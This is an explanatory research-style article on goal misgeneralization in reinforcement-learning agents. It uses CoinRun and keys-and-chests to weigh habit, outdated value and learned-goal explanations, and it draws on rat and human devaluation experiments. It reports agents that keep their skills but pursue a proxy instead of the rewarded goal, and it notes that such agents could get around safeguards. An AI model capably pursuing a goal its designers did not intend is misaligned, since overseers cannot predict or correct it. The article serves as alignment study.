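# Habit, Outdated Value or Learned Goal: Explaining Agents That Pursue the Wrong Thing After Training

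## The behaviour in question and three explanations of it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reported the first experiments designed to demonstrate it, using agents trained on altered video games.

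In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward, worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters then moved it to random spots, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

In keys and chests, a maze game, the agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to pick up every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

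This error has three possible explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of autonomous AI, gives a common one: the CoinRun agent learned the goal "go to the end of the level" instead of the goal "collect the coin". That may be right, but the agent could also be acting out of habit, like a person who drives to the old office on the first morning of a new job. Or it could be relying on an estimate that needs updating, like an investor who holds a stock because of last year's forecast. Telling these explanations apart takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

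### Policy, reward, actor and critic

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training systems to make sequences of decisions. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic loop, in which an agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action, and receives a new observation. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In CoinRun, the observation is the picture on the game screen, the actions are movements such as running and jumping, and the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise.

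The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained choose their actions from pixels alone. The reward goes to the learning algorithm, which uses it to adjust the weights, the numerical settings that determine how the network responds to an image.

Reward usually comes well after the actions that lead to it. A jump near the start of a level earns no reward, but the agent cannot reach the coin without it. Most methods therefore also estimate value, the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation onward. Later rewards count for slightly less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a coin with a reward of 10 that is a hundred steps away adds about 9.05 to the current value.

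Their agents learned through an actor-critic method called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, identifies the actor as the policy and the critic as the value function. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic predicts future reward as a single number. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's prediction before the step with the reward received plus the discounted prediction after it. Training makes the action more likely in that situation if the result was better than predicted, and less likely if it was worse. Suppose the prediction rises from 6 to 8 over a jump that itself pays nothing. The error is then roughly +2, and the jump becomes more probable. PPO as used here combines such errors over several steps. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control*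 (2026), a beginner's tutorial, explains that the critic is useful because learning only from the total reward of a whole episode is noisy and slow.

The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated CoinRun levels with different layouts, so memorizing a path would have been of little use. But the coin was always at the end of the level. The end of the level was therefore a proxy, a feature that accompanied reward throughout training but did not earn it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a general explanation of why training leaves such a flaw in place. If situations where the proxy and the true goal require different actions are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy scores almost as well as the best possible policy, so maximizing average reward barely favours the best policy.

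At test time the designers changed the environment but kept the reward rule the same. A coin still gave a reward of 10 and opening a chest still gave a reward, but the old behaviour now led to different outcomes.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent earns low reward in the changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They contrast this with a capability failure, where the agent does nothing sensible. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in a paper also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, give examples of both from an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. It showed goal misgeneralization when they paired it with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, because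 it skilfully followed the guide through every obstacle while losing points throughout.

Under their definition, behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if an observer can view it as performing some task well, whether or not the network represents that goal anywhere. They add that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, since otherwise the failure would be one of capability. Goal misgeneralization in this sense describes behaviour, and it is a further claim that a misgeneralized goal, in a stricter sense, produces that behaviour. Other explanations are also possible.

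### Habit

A habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome it now brings. The word covers two mechanisms that behave very differently in a new environment.

One is the fixed action sequence. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, use the example of tying one's shoes, where a person decides once to tie them and then makes each movement without evaluating it. This control is "open-loop", meaning that nothing learned during the sequence affects the rest of it. A CoinRun agent built like this would run right for thirty steps, jump, run right for twelve more, and so on. It would clear a level that matched its sequence but fall into the first unfamiliar pit in the next level.

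The other mechanism is the stimulus-response rule, a direct link from a type of situation to an action. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, point out that this is the traditional understanding of habit in psychology. An example is the rule set "open ground ahead, run right; gap ahead, jump". These rules can take an agent through thousands of levels it has never seen, because each new picture triggers a suitable response. Such an agent is flexible about its route, but it is rigid in that the outcome plays no part in what it does. If the end of the level became a pit of spikes that looked like ordinary ground, the rules would send the agent into it.

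On this view, repetition strengthens habits, and some human evidence supports this. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often participants performed a response independently of how much it was worth. More frequent choices in training produced stronger habits at test, and habit strength measured this way had little relation to measures based on value.

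Separating habit from stored value is useful for trained agents, because a stored estimate of reward can be wrong and later corrected in a way that a direct link between picture and action cannot. Much of the neuroscience literature equates habit with a stored estimate of reward, but Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in the chapter *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* for separating the two.

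### Outdated value

An outdated value estimate is a stored prediction of future reward that was correct in training but has not been updated since the environment changed. On this explanation, the agent runs to the end because it still has a high value estimate for doing so, learned when reaching the end was rewarded.

Such an agent need not hold any picture of where its actions lead. Morris and Cushman describe the difference with a driver at a junction. One driver has learned that a left turn leads to a certain street, and that this street is the quickest way to work. Another has only learned that turning left here is good. Methods that store the verdict without the reasons are called model-free, and the best-known of them is Q-learning. It keeps a value Q(s,a) for taking action a in situation s, and after each step it revises that value as follows:

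Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value stored for any action a′ available there. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and its stored value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the update closes.

If the last step of a level used to end at a coin worth 10, its stored value is 10. Once the coin is elsewhere, the next visit gives r = 0, and no later value enters the sum because the episode ends there. With α = 0.5, the new value is 10 + 0.5 × (0 − 10) = 5. Three more visits reduce it to 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625, so four visits remove almost 94 percent of the original estimate.

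Earlier steps take longer. The value of the step before the last depends on the last step's stored value, and on the first unrewarded visit that value has not yet fallen. If γ is 1 for simplicity, and both steps begin at 10, the two estimates develop like this:

| Unrewarded visits | Value of the last step | Value of the step before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
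| 3 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 3.125 |

The correction spreads backwards one step at a time. With this simple form of the method, the opening moves in a level several hundred steps long could keep a high value for many episodes after the end of the level had lost its own. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) treat this as a general drawback of storing predictions. An agent with an internal model of its environment can change one entry, such as "this route is closed", and recompute what follows, while an agent with stored values has to relearn every value that depended on the old fact.

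By the same arithmetic, behaviour driven by an outdated value weakens as disappointments accumulate, provided the agent is still learning. This pattern helps distinguish it from habit, which can persist after values have changed. Miller and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between action A, which earned a reward half the time, and action B, which never did. After 1,000 trials they swapped the odds. B soon had the higher value, but habit strength, which in their model depends only on how often the agent has taken each action, stayed higher for A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time.

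### Misgeneralized goal

A misgeneralized goal is an outcome, other than the intended one, that the agent adapts its actions to reach when circumstances change. The adaptation is the most important part of this definition, because regularly reaching an outcome is only weak evidence of having it as a goal. A ball regularly reaches the bottom of a hill. The claim that an agent has a goal becomes substantial when the agent takes another route after its usual one is blocked, or changes its actions to reach the outcome in a new place. We can then predict many different actions from one statement about the outcome, including actions that training never rewarded in that situation.

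This requirement is stricter than Shah and colleagues' definition. Under their definition, an agent whose stimulus-response rules reliably bring it to the end of ordinary levels already behaves consistently with the goal of getting there. Whether an agent meets the stricter requirement depends on what it does when the rules' usual conditions no longer hold.

The learned-goal explanation does not require the agent to make explicit plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also counts representations that a model-free policy has learned implicitly as internally represented goals, as long as they play a role analogous to that of an explicit reward model. For example, a network could in principle compute something like "the exit is up and to the left" and steer by it without simulating future steps.

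A misgeneralized goal also involves a different kind of mistake from an outdated value. An agent with an outdated value wrongly predicts the reward at the end of the level, and evidence about that reward corrects the prediction. An agent whose goal is to reach the end itself makes no false prediction about reward, because its actions do not depend on one. Evidence that the end gives no reward would not change its reason for going there, unless further training changed the network.

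It may be hard to tell which outcome an agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues suggest that their CoinRun agent aims for the right-hand end of the level, but note that "navigate to a tall, left-facing wall" would fit the ordinary test levels equally well. The explanations also do not always exclude one another. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, argue that in animals and people a goal-directed process selects habits as a means to its ends, and that whole chunks of behaviour run automatically once selected. A game-playing network might likewise combine a reflex for jumping over saws with a more goal-like process for choosing a direction.

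### What the design of the agents rules out

Before any further experiment, three facts about how Langosco and colleagues built and tested their agents narrow the possibilities.

The network has no memory. Its architecture follows an earlier design called IMPALA, but it lacks the recurrent part that would carry information from one step to the next, and it receives only one frame at a time. Each action is sampled from probabilities that depend only on the current frame. An agent would have to count steps to run right for thirty steps and then jump, and this network cannot store a count. This rules out a fixed action sequence, in the literal sense of a timed routine, as an explanation.

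A chain of stimulus-response links is still a possible explanation. Each frame triggers an action, which produces the next frame. In a level that never changes, this chain would look the same as a memorized sequence. Langosco and colleagues remark that agents trained without enough variety tend to memorize simple action sequences. A memoryless network could do so only through such a chain.

Because the agent has no memory, it also keeps no record of having run past a coin once the coin has left the screen. The network gets information about the past only if it is visible in the picture. For example, keys and chests displays the collected keys in the top right corner.

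If every network that maps frames to actions counted as a set of stimulus-response rules, and therefore as acting from habit, the word "habit" would distinguish nothing, because every memoryless policy is such a mapping, including the best possible one. An agent that finds the shortest way to the coin from any position also maps frames to actions. The useful distinction is how the mapping is organized, specifically whether the responses to altered frames change together in a way that would still bring about one particular outcome.

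The next constraint is that the agent's weights are frozen at test. In nearly all of their experiments, Langosco and colleagues used a zero-shot protocol, in which the agent does not meet the test environment during training. As that term is ordinarily used, the agent does not learn during the test either, so the update formula above never runs. If the network estimates the value of the end of the level at 10, the estimate is still 10 after a thousand unrewarded visits, and without memory the agent cannot adjust in any other way.

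When a rat keeps pressing a lever long after the food has stopped, its persistence is informative because the rat could have learned to stop. A frozen, memoryless network cannot learn, so it would persist over many episodes whether the cause was habit, an outdated value or a misgeneralized goal. Evidence for one explanation over the others has to come from how the agent responds to different frames, or from inside the network.

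During training, the critic's predictions determine which actions become more likely, but the actor doesn't use them to compute its output during play. Deleting the critic's final output after training would therefore not change how the agent plays. *Learning to Play* notes that Q-learning, by contrast, has no separate representation of a policy, and the agent looks up the stored values and takes the action with the highest one. In such an agent, an outdated value causes the outdated behaviour, and lowering that value enough would change the behaviour at once.

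The explanation "it runs to the end because it still predicts 10 there" therefore cannot be true in the direct sense for the agents of Langosco and colleagues, at least if the prediction is the critic's. It could still be true in a historical sense. During training, the critic's predictions were correct and strengthened the actor's tendency to run to the end, which the actor has kept. The actor and critic also share the early layers that process the image, so learning to predict reward helped shape the visual features the actor relies on. But after training, the historical version explains only where the actor's dispositions came from, not whether they are stimulus-response rules or a goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues also found a situation in which the actor moves away from the place the critic values most.

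The outdated-value explanation could still hold if the actor's own layers contain something that works like an estimate of reward, separate from the critic. This is compatible with the architecture, but showing it would take evidence from inside the network. Without that evidence, this explanation is hard to distinguish from a misgeneralized goal, since in both cases the agent steers toward whatever scores highest on some internal quantity.

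### Why the choice matters

The three explanations can predict the same action at every step of the levels the experimenters used, but they differ on levels that nobody has tried. Suppose an agent must climb back to the left to leave a CoinRun level. An agent following a rule to run right on open ground would move away from the exit. An agent with the goal of reaching the end of the level would turn around, if it could recognize the end. The behaviour of a value-based agent would depend on whether its stored values follow the end of the level or rightward movement. If learning were switched on, a number of unrewarded visits would gradually remove either preference.

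These differences also affect how much harm a failure could do. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent which capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one risks only accidents. A stimulus-response agent falls somewhere between the two. It may be very capable under familiar conditions, but it does not adapt its behaviour to get around an obstacle, which is an advantage when the obstacle is a safeguard.

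The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a policy that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should help if the policy fails because it predicts the world badly, but could make matters worse if the reward model is systematically biased, since the policy would then plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

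## Experiments that separate habits from goals, and their limits for trained networks

Rats cannot report why they press a lever, so psychologists had to tell habits from goals by behaviour alone. A hungry rat that earns food by pressing might press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it, or because the sight of the lever triggers the press. Drummond and Niv (2024) connect the first explanation to Edward Tolman and the second to Edward Thorndike. On Tolman's account, the rat should press less when the food loses its value or when pressing stops producing it. On Thorndike's account, reward has strengthened a link from the situation to the response. That link does not include the outcome, so neither change should affect pressing until the rat has had new experience with the lever.

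### Making the food worthless

An outcome-devaluation experiment makes an outcome worthless to the subject, then checks whether the subject still works for it without further reward. Adams and Dickinson (1981) reported two such experiments in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*.

During training, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. The experimenters then gave one group of rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually do this by letting the animal eat the food and then injecting lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it produced nothing. Those with an aversion to the earned food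 pressed less than the control rats.

Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. Later tests with the foods confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have stored information about which food the lever produced.

The test has to run without reward because feedback would make habitual and goal-directed rats behave alike. If each press still delivered the food, even a rat acting purely from habit would taste something disgusting and, through ordinary learning, press less the next time. When no food arrives, neither group learns anything new about the food's value, and any discouragement from the empty magazine affects both groups alike. A rat can then press less for the devalued food only by combining two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

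Adams (1982) found that this ability to adjust depends on training. After moderate training, devaluation reduced pressing, but after extensive training the rats went on pressing for food they no longer wanted. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews the conditions under which this happens. Rats that could perform two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Entering the food magazine, the last step before eating, apparently also remained sensitive, although the evidence is weaker. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, prevented the change to habit. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, further forward, made even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation.

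### Cutting the link, and changing the route

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before and makes the action pointless. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, following work by Hammond, describes what an animal learns about an action as a comparison of two probabilities, which can be written as a difference:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose food arrives in 5 percent of the seconds in which a rat presses a lever and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. The experimenter then adds food in 5 percent of the seconds without a press. Food follows presses as often as before, but ΔP is now zero because the rat would get the same amount by doing nothing. A rat that presses in order to get food should slow down. A habitual rat should continue, because a direct link from lever to press contains no comparison with doing nothing, and food still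 follows some of the presses.

Experimenters can also change where an action leads. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, list this as one of three classic tests, with devaluation and changes in the probability of reward. They note that some agents handle new rewards well and new routes badly. An example is the successor representation, a table of how often each situation will lead to every other. Carvalho and colleagues define its entries M(s,s′) as the expected future visits to s′ after starting from s, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these by the reward R of each place gives a value:

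V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

For example, a maze might have a junction where the left door leads to a red room worth 10 and the right door to a blue room worth 4. The table lists the red room after the left door. If the agent learns that the red room is now worth 0, the value of the left door immediately falls from 10 to 0, and the agent turns right. If the experimenter instead swaps the rooms and keeps their rewards the same, the table still lists the red room on the left, so the agent goes left and receives 4 until repeated visits have corrected the entry. An agent with a full model of the maze can handle either change as soon as it learns of it, while an agent that stores only one number for each door has to try the doors again after either change.

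An agent that passes a devaluation test may therefore still be unable to find a new way to reach an outcome, and the ability to do so defines a misgeneralized goal.

### Whether habits store any value

Daw and colleagues proposed an influential explanation of the rat results, in which habits are stored values and goal-directed actions come from planning. They represent the lever task as a small tree. Pressing the lever puts food in the magazine, and entering the magazine then leads to eating, which is worth 1. Other orders of action lead to nothing. A planning rat works out the value of pressing by following the branches to the end, so if eating is now worth 0, pressing is too. A rat that relies on stored values has only the number 1 attached to the lever press. That number is not linked to any particular food, so it stays the same even when the rat knows the food has become disgusting. In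 their model, it changes only after the rat has pressed the lever and experienced the devalued outcome.

The theory also explains why training matters. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on whichever system has the more certain estimate. Planning uses early experience efficiently, because one new fact about the food immediately affects every action that leads to it. But each step of the search adds some error. Stored values take longer to become accurate, but looking them up doesn't add this error. With enough practice, the stored value of the lever press becomes more reliable than planning. Entering the magazine is only one step from the food, so planning remains more reliable for that action. Planning also remains more reliable when there are two actions and two foods, because the same amount of experience is spread more thinly. Simulations reproduced this pattern.

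Miller and colleagues, whose model builds habits from repetition alone, dispute this. One objection, in the chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning adjusts actions based on past rewards, whereas psychologists since William James have described habits as the product of repetition, rewarded or not.

An equation makes the difference concrete. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, compute habit strength H, a number between 0 and 1, as follows:

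H(next) = H − d·H + g·(1 − H)·B·C

B is 1 if the person performs the action and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the usual cue is present, and d and g set the rates of decay and growth. The equation has no reward term. With H at 0.5, d at 0.01 and g at 0.1, one more performance raises habit strength H to 0.545, whether or not it is rewarded. Under the Q-learning rule, the same performance without a reward lowers the action's stored value.

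In two field studies of toothbrushing, Zhang and colleagues found that this computed strength predicted later brushing better than participants' own reports of their habits. They did not compare it with a model of stored values, so the finding shows that repetition helps predict behaviour but does not settle the dispute. Nebe and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they varied repetition separately from value. Modelling in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) also supports the view that habits are learned through repetition alone. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) still takes the older view, describing model-free control, its equivalent of habit, as the retrieval of stored action values.

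A failed devaluation test is evidence for either a habit or an outdated value, and cannot decide between them. Zhang and colleagues recall a press conference at which the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, told people to stop shaking hands and then shook the hand of a medical expert. A direct link from greeting to handshake would produce this slip, and so would a stored value for handshakes that the new advice had not updated. Both explanations predict that the behavior will persist in a test without reward. Their predictions differ only as unrewarded experience accumulates or when an experimenter varies repetition and reward independently, which is why habit and outdated value count as separate hypotheses.

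An actor trained with PPO fits neither theory neatly. Its learning resembles Thorndike's account, in which reward strengthens actions, in that repetition without a prediction error does not strengthen its actions. But the trained actor could also resemble habits as Miller and colleagues describe them, in that it need not contain any estimate of reward.

### Five failures to create habits in people

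Research on people gives reason to doubt that long training reliably produces habits, so a network that has played millions of steps has not necessarily formed them. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five unsuccessful attempts to make human behaviour insensitive to devaluation through extra practice.

In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal at a signal to avoid a shock to the left or right wrist. One group practised with each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students they had done so, and tested them without any shocks. Responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for the other wrist. The group that trained longer did not adjust significantly less.

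A second version replaced the shocks with loud noises and gave 72 participants 4, 48 or 96 practice trials per signal. Responses to the harmless signal fell by 79 percent overall. The amount of training had no statistically significant effect, and the group with the most practice was no less flexible than the group with the least. In a third experiment, participants earned coins by pressing keys, and a supposed stock market crash then made some of the coins costly to collect. Practising a response 160 times instead of 32 did not produce more slips. The remaining two experiments tried and failed to replicate a study by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), the only earlier demonstration in people that extensive training produces habits.

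These results do not show that people lack habits, since a few hundred laboratory trials are few compared with years of daily routine. Other methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that habits formed with longer training on a smartphone app. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, although the experimenters had to exclude between 30 and 50 percent of participants and have not yet compared the task with other measures of habit. The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to what controls a behaviour, and it is better to test this directly.

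A failed devaluation test can also have more than one explanation. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people with compulsive disorders may keep working for a devalued outcome because their goal-directed control is weak, even though their habits are of ordinary strength. The devaluation may also be too mild. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue associated with an outcome prompts people to perform the action that produces it. Letting people eat their fill of a food left these responses intact, while a strong and complete devaluation disrupted them substantially.

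### Why the test fails on a frozen network

The participants in these experiments could find out that the outcome had changed. The rats fell ill after eating, and the students saw the experimenter disconnect the electrodes. A network with frozen weights and no memory that cannot observe reward receives no comparable signal.

If an experimenter sets the reward for the coin to zero but changes nothing on the screen, the CoinRun agent behaves exactly as before. This behavior is certain under all three explanations, so observing it doesn't change their relative odds.

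This is true even of a frozen agent that plans. Its model of which outcomes are rewarding would be part of its weights, which the experimenter has not changed, so it would still assign the old values to the outcomes it considers when planning. By the criterion used for rats, we would call its behaviour a habit, even though it chooses every action by looking ahead.

*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry and were tested when less hungry. They pressed as much as rats that were still hungry, unless they had already eaten the food in their less hungry state. Rats without that experience had not learned that the food was now worth less to them, so their continued pressing was little evidence of whether they had a goal. The experience had less effect after longer training, but a further experiment found that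 this was because the rats had eaten the food many times while hungry, not because they had pressed the lever many times. With enough re-exposure to the food, even the overtrained rats adjusted.

An experimenter might try to signal to a network that coins have lost their value, for instance by painting them grey. A frozen network can use this signal only if grey had some meaning in training. But if training included grey coins, the network may have learned a separate response to them, so avoiding them would not be evidence of a goal. A better experiment would teach the network what grey means using other objects, then show it a grey coin for the first time at test. An agent that ignored the coin would have combined two things it had learned separately, as the rats did. The limit also doesn't apply to agents that receive new evidence while they act, or to language models, which an experimenter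 can tell in words that the coins are worthless.

### Tests that a frozen network can respond to

A network with frozen weights can still react to changes in its input. Useful substitutes for devaluation therefore change the input image, or the network's internal response to it, so that the explanations predict different actions.

**Moving the target** means placing the suspected goal where the agent's usual actions don't lead, such as putting the exit on the left for an agent that has always run right. If the agent turns around once, that is only weak evidence of a goal, because a simple rule such as "if an exit is visible on the left, run left" would produce the same behavior. The evidence is stronger if the agent reaches a target that requires several different actions, including some that first take it farther away.

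**Blocking the usual route** tests more directly whether the agent adapts its means. Mugan and colleagues describe trying to pass through blocked paths as a typical error of stored policies. However, a network trained in thousands of mazes may have met walls across its path before, and may get around a new one by following a learned rule. The barrier should therefore differ from those in training, but then the network may fail to recognize it. A control level can help by placing the same barrier between the agent and something it is known to pursue. If the agent gets past the barrier there but not in the main test, incompetence is unlikely to explain the failure.

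**A detour test** measures how much an agent gives up for an outcome. Suppose a game has a coin worth 10 and a star that often appeared alongside reward in training but never earned any. The coin is 20 steps away and the star is 10 steps away in the opposite direction, so fetching the star first delays the coin by 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, going straight to the coin is worth 10 × 0.999²⁰, or about 9.80. If the star is worth v to the agent, fetching it first is worth about 0.99v + 9.61, so the detour is worthwhile when v is greater than roughly 0.2. If the star is 100 steps away, the threshold rises to about 2. The distance at which the agent stops fetching the star gives an estimate of v, assuming that the agent discounts delayed reward at the rate used in training.

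Varying the star's distance is a weak test because a rule such as "walk to any star nearby" would also produce detours that stop beyond a certain range. A more informative test keeps the star in place and changes what the agent loses by fetching it. Suppose the star is at the bottom of a drop that the agent cannot climb back up. In one level the coin is also at the bottom, and in another it stays at the top, so jumping down means losing it. A response triggered by the star alone would be the same in both levels. An agent that weighs the two outcomes and wants the coin more should jump only when the coin is below. An agent that jumps in both levels might want the star more than the coin or might be responding to the star alone, so the result is clearest when the agent changes its choice.

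An agent that weighs outcomes need not have a misgeneralized goal in the strict sense, because an agent with an outdated estimate that stars bring reward would make the same trade. A detour also doesn't show whether the agent seeks the star for itself (terminally) or as a means to something else (instrumentally). Testing this requires a level in which the star visibly no longer leads to anything.

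**Editing an internal representation** changes the network's activity without changing the game. If some of that activity represents the target's location, an experimenter can alter it to represent another location, as researchers have done with maze-playing agents. An agent that steers towards the target should then head for the new location by whatever route is available. If the edit only makes the agent move erratically, it has probably damaged something more general.

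The method is also the nearest equivalent to devaluation. Suppose the actor contains a quantity that behaves like a prediction of reward, rising and falling with the reward each situation brought in training. Lowering it for one outcome would correspond to making the rats ill. If the agent then stops pursuing that outcome but keeps its other skills, an outdated value was controlling its choice. If it keeps pursuing the outcome by new routes, its pursuit did not depend on the prediction. Almost no purely behavioural test of a frozen network can separate an outdated value from a misgeneralized goal in this way, but the method depends on finding such a quantity and identifying it correctly.

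### Resuming learning

The most obvious remedy is to let the network learn again so that unrewarded episodes can affect it, but any result is ambiguous.

When the end of a level brings less reward than the critic predicted, PPO makes the last action less likely by changing the weights that contributed to it. In a network of stimulus-response rules, this weakens the responses. In a network with an internal estimate of reward, it can lower that estimate, and in one with a misgeneralized goal, it can weaken the goal. All three agents gradually stop going to the end, and how quickly they stop depends on the learning rate and the network's structure as well as on what controlled the behaviour. By the time an agent has stopped, the updates have also changed the network whose behaviour the experimenter wanted to explain.

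Persistence would be no easier to interpret. The critic learns too, and once it predicts 0 for the end of the level, arriving there without reward produces no further prediction error. If the agent has not found anything better, PPO gets little signal to change the actor, so the agent may keep running to the end whether the cause is a habit, an outdated value or a learned goal.

Resumed learning is more useful when paired with a later test. The experimenter can remove the reward in levels where the agent reaches the outcome by one route, freeze the network again, and test it where the same outcome requires other actions. If the extra training changed only separate responses, the agent should still pursue the outcome by the other route. If the network uses a shared estimate or goal, that pursuit should weaken too. The test is imperfect because the responses may rely on the same visual features,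 so changing one response could also change another.

The predictions below assume that the agent can perceive the change and has the skills to respond to it. The predictions for outdated value also depend on whether the agent's value estimate is tied to an action or to a visible outcome. A value tied to an action, such as running right, works much like a habit, while one tied to a visible outcome can guide the agent to a new place, much as a goal would.

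| Test | Habit | Outdated value | Misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reward, with weights frozen and frames unchanged | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Visibly stop the action from producing the outcome | Continues | Continues if the value belongs to the action | Switches to an action that still produces the outcome |
| Move the target | Follows the old cues | Follows the target if the value belongs to it | Reaches the target, by new means if necessary |
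| Block the usual route | Keeps trying it, unless a trained rule covers the barrier | Keeps trying it if the estimate ignores the barrier | Takes another open route |
| Raise the price of a detour | Responds as before | Stops when the cost exceeds the predicted reward | Stops when the cost exceeds what the outcome is worth to the agent |
| Edit the represented position of the target | Changes little, or moves erratically | Heads for the new position if the value belongs to the target | Heads for the new position by a suitable route |
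| Lower an internal prediction of reward | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Resume learning without reward | Weakens if training changes the responses | Weakens as the estimate falls | Weakens if training changes the goal |

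## CoinRun: the agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple first case for these predictions because its levels run in one direction. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which touching any obstacle, fixed or moving, kills the agent. A level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin, or reaches 1,000 steps. The designers wanted existing algorithms to be able to master the game, and with enough levels and training time, their agents learned to play almost optimally on all of them.

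Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, or about 2,000 steps per level. The coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end of each level, and touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never had to do anything after it arrived. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, reaching the wall no longer ended the episode, and the agent could have hundreds of steps left in a place where it had spent almost no time during training.

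The agent did not use those steps to go back for the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a blog post about the experiment, describes an agent that reaches the far right end and takes the coin only if it happens to run or jump into it. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows an agent jumping against the right wall indefinitely while the coin is visible on the ground behind it. The randomly selected recordings on the web page *coinrun videos*, from a replication by Shah and colleagues, show the same pattern. The agent dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end, and earns nothing before time runs out.

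### Whether the coin makes any difference

An agent that crosses a whole level will hit some coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects does not show whether it is looking for them. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would collect it anyway. Their agent ran past the coin to the end somewhat less often than such a policy would, even though in training it had never seen a coin anywhere but the end of a level. That could mean the coin attracted it slightly.

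Shah and colleagues found almost no such attraction. They trained agents with a different algorithm, V-MPO, on nearly 100 million levels, and gave the network a memory component. At test they chose a random horizontal position for the coin and let it fall until it landed on something solid. Across ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each, the agents earned on average nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The same networks played both versions, with the same skill at jumping and staying alive, so only the coin's visibility differed. The agents probably collected coins only when they happened to run into them. A lack of memory does not explain the error, since these agents could have remembered a coin after it left the screen.

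Armstrong and colleagues made a less direct comparison. They repeated the original training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, where it took the coin 59.13 percent of the time. Their baseline, which switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right, took the coin 55.50 percent of the time. If the baseline also played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, so chance does not explain the 3.63-point gap.

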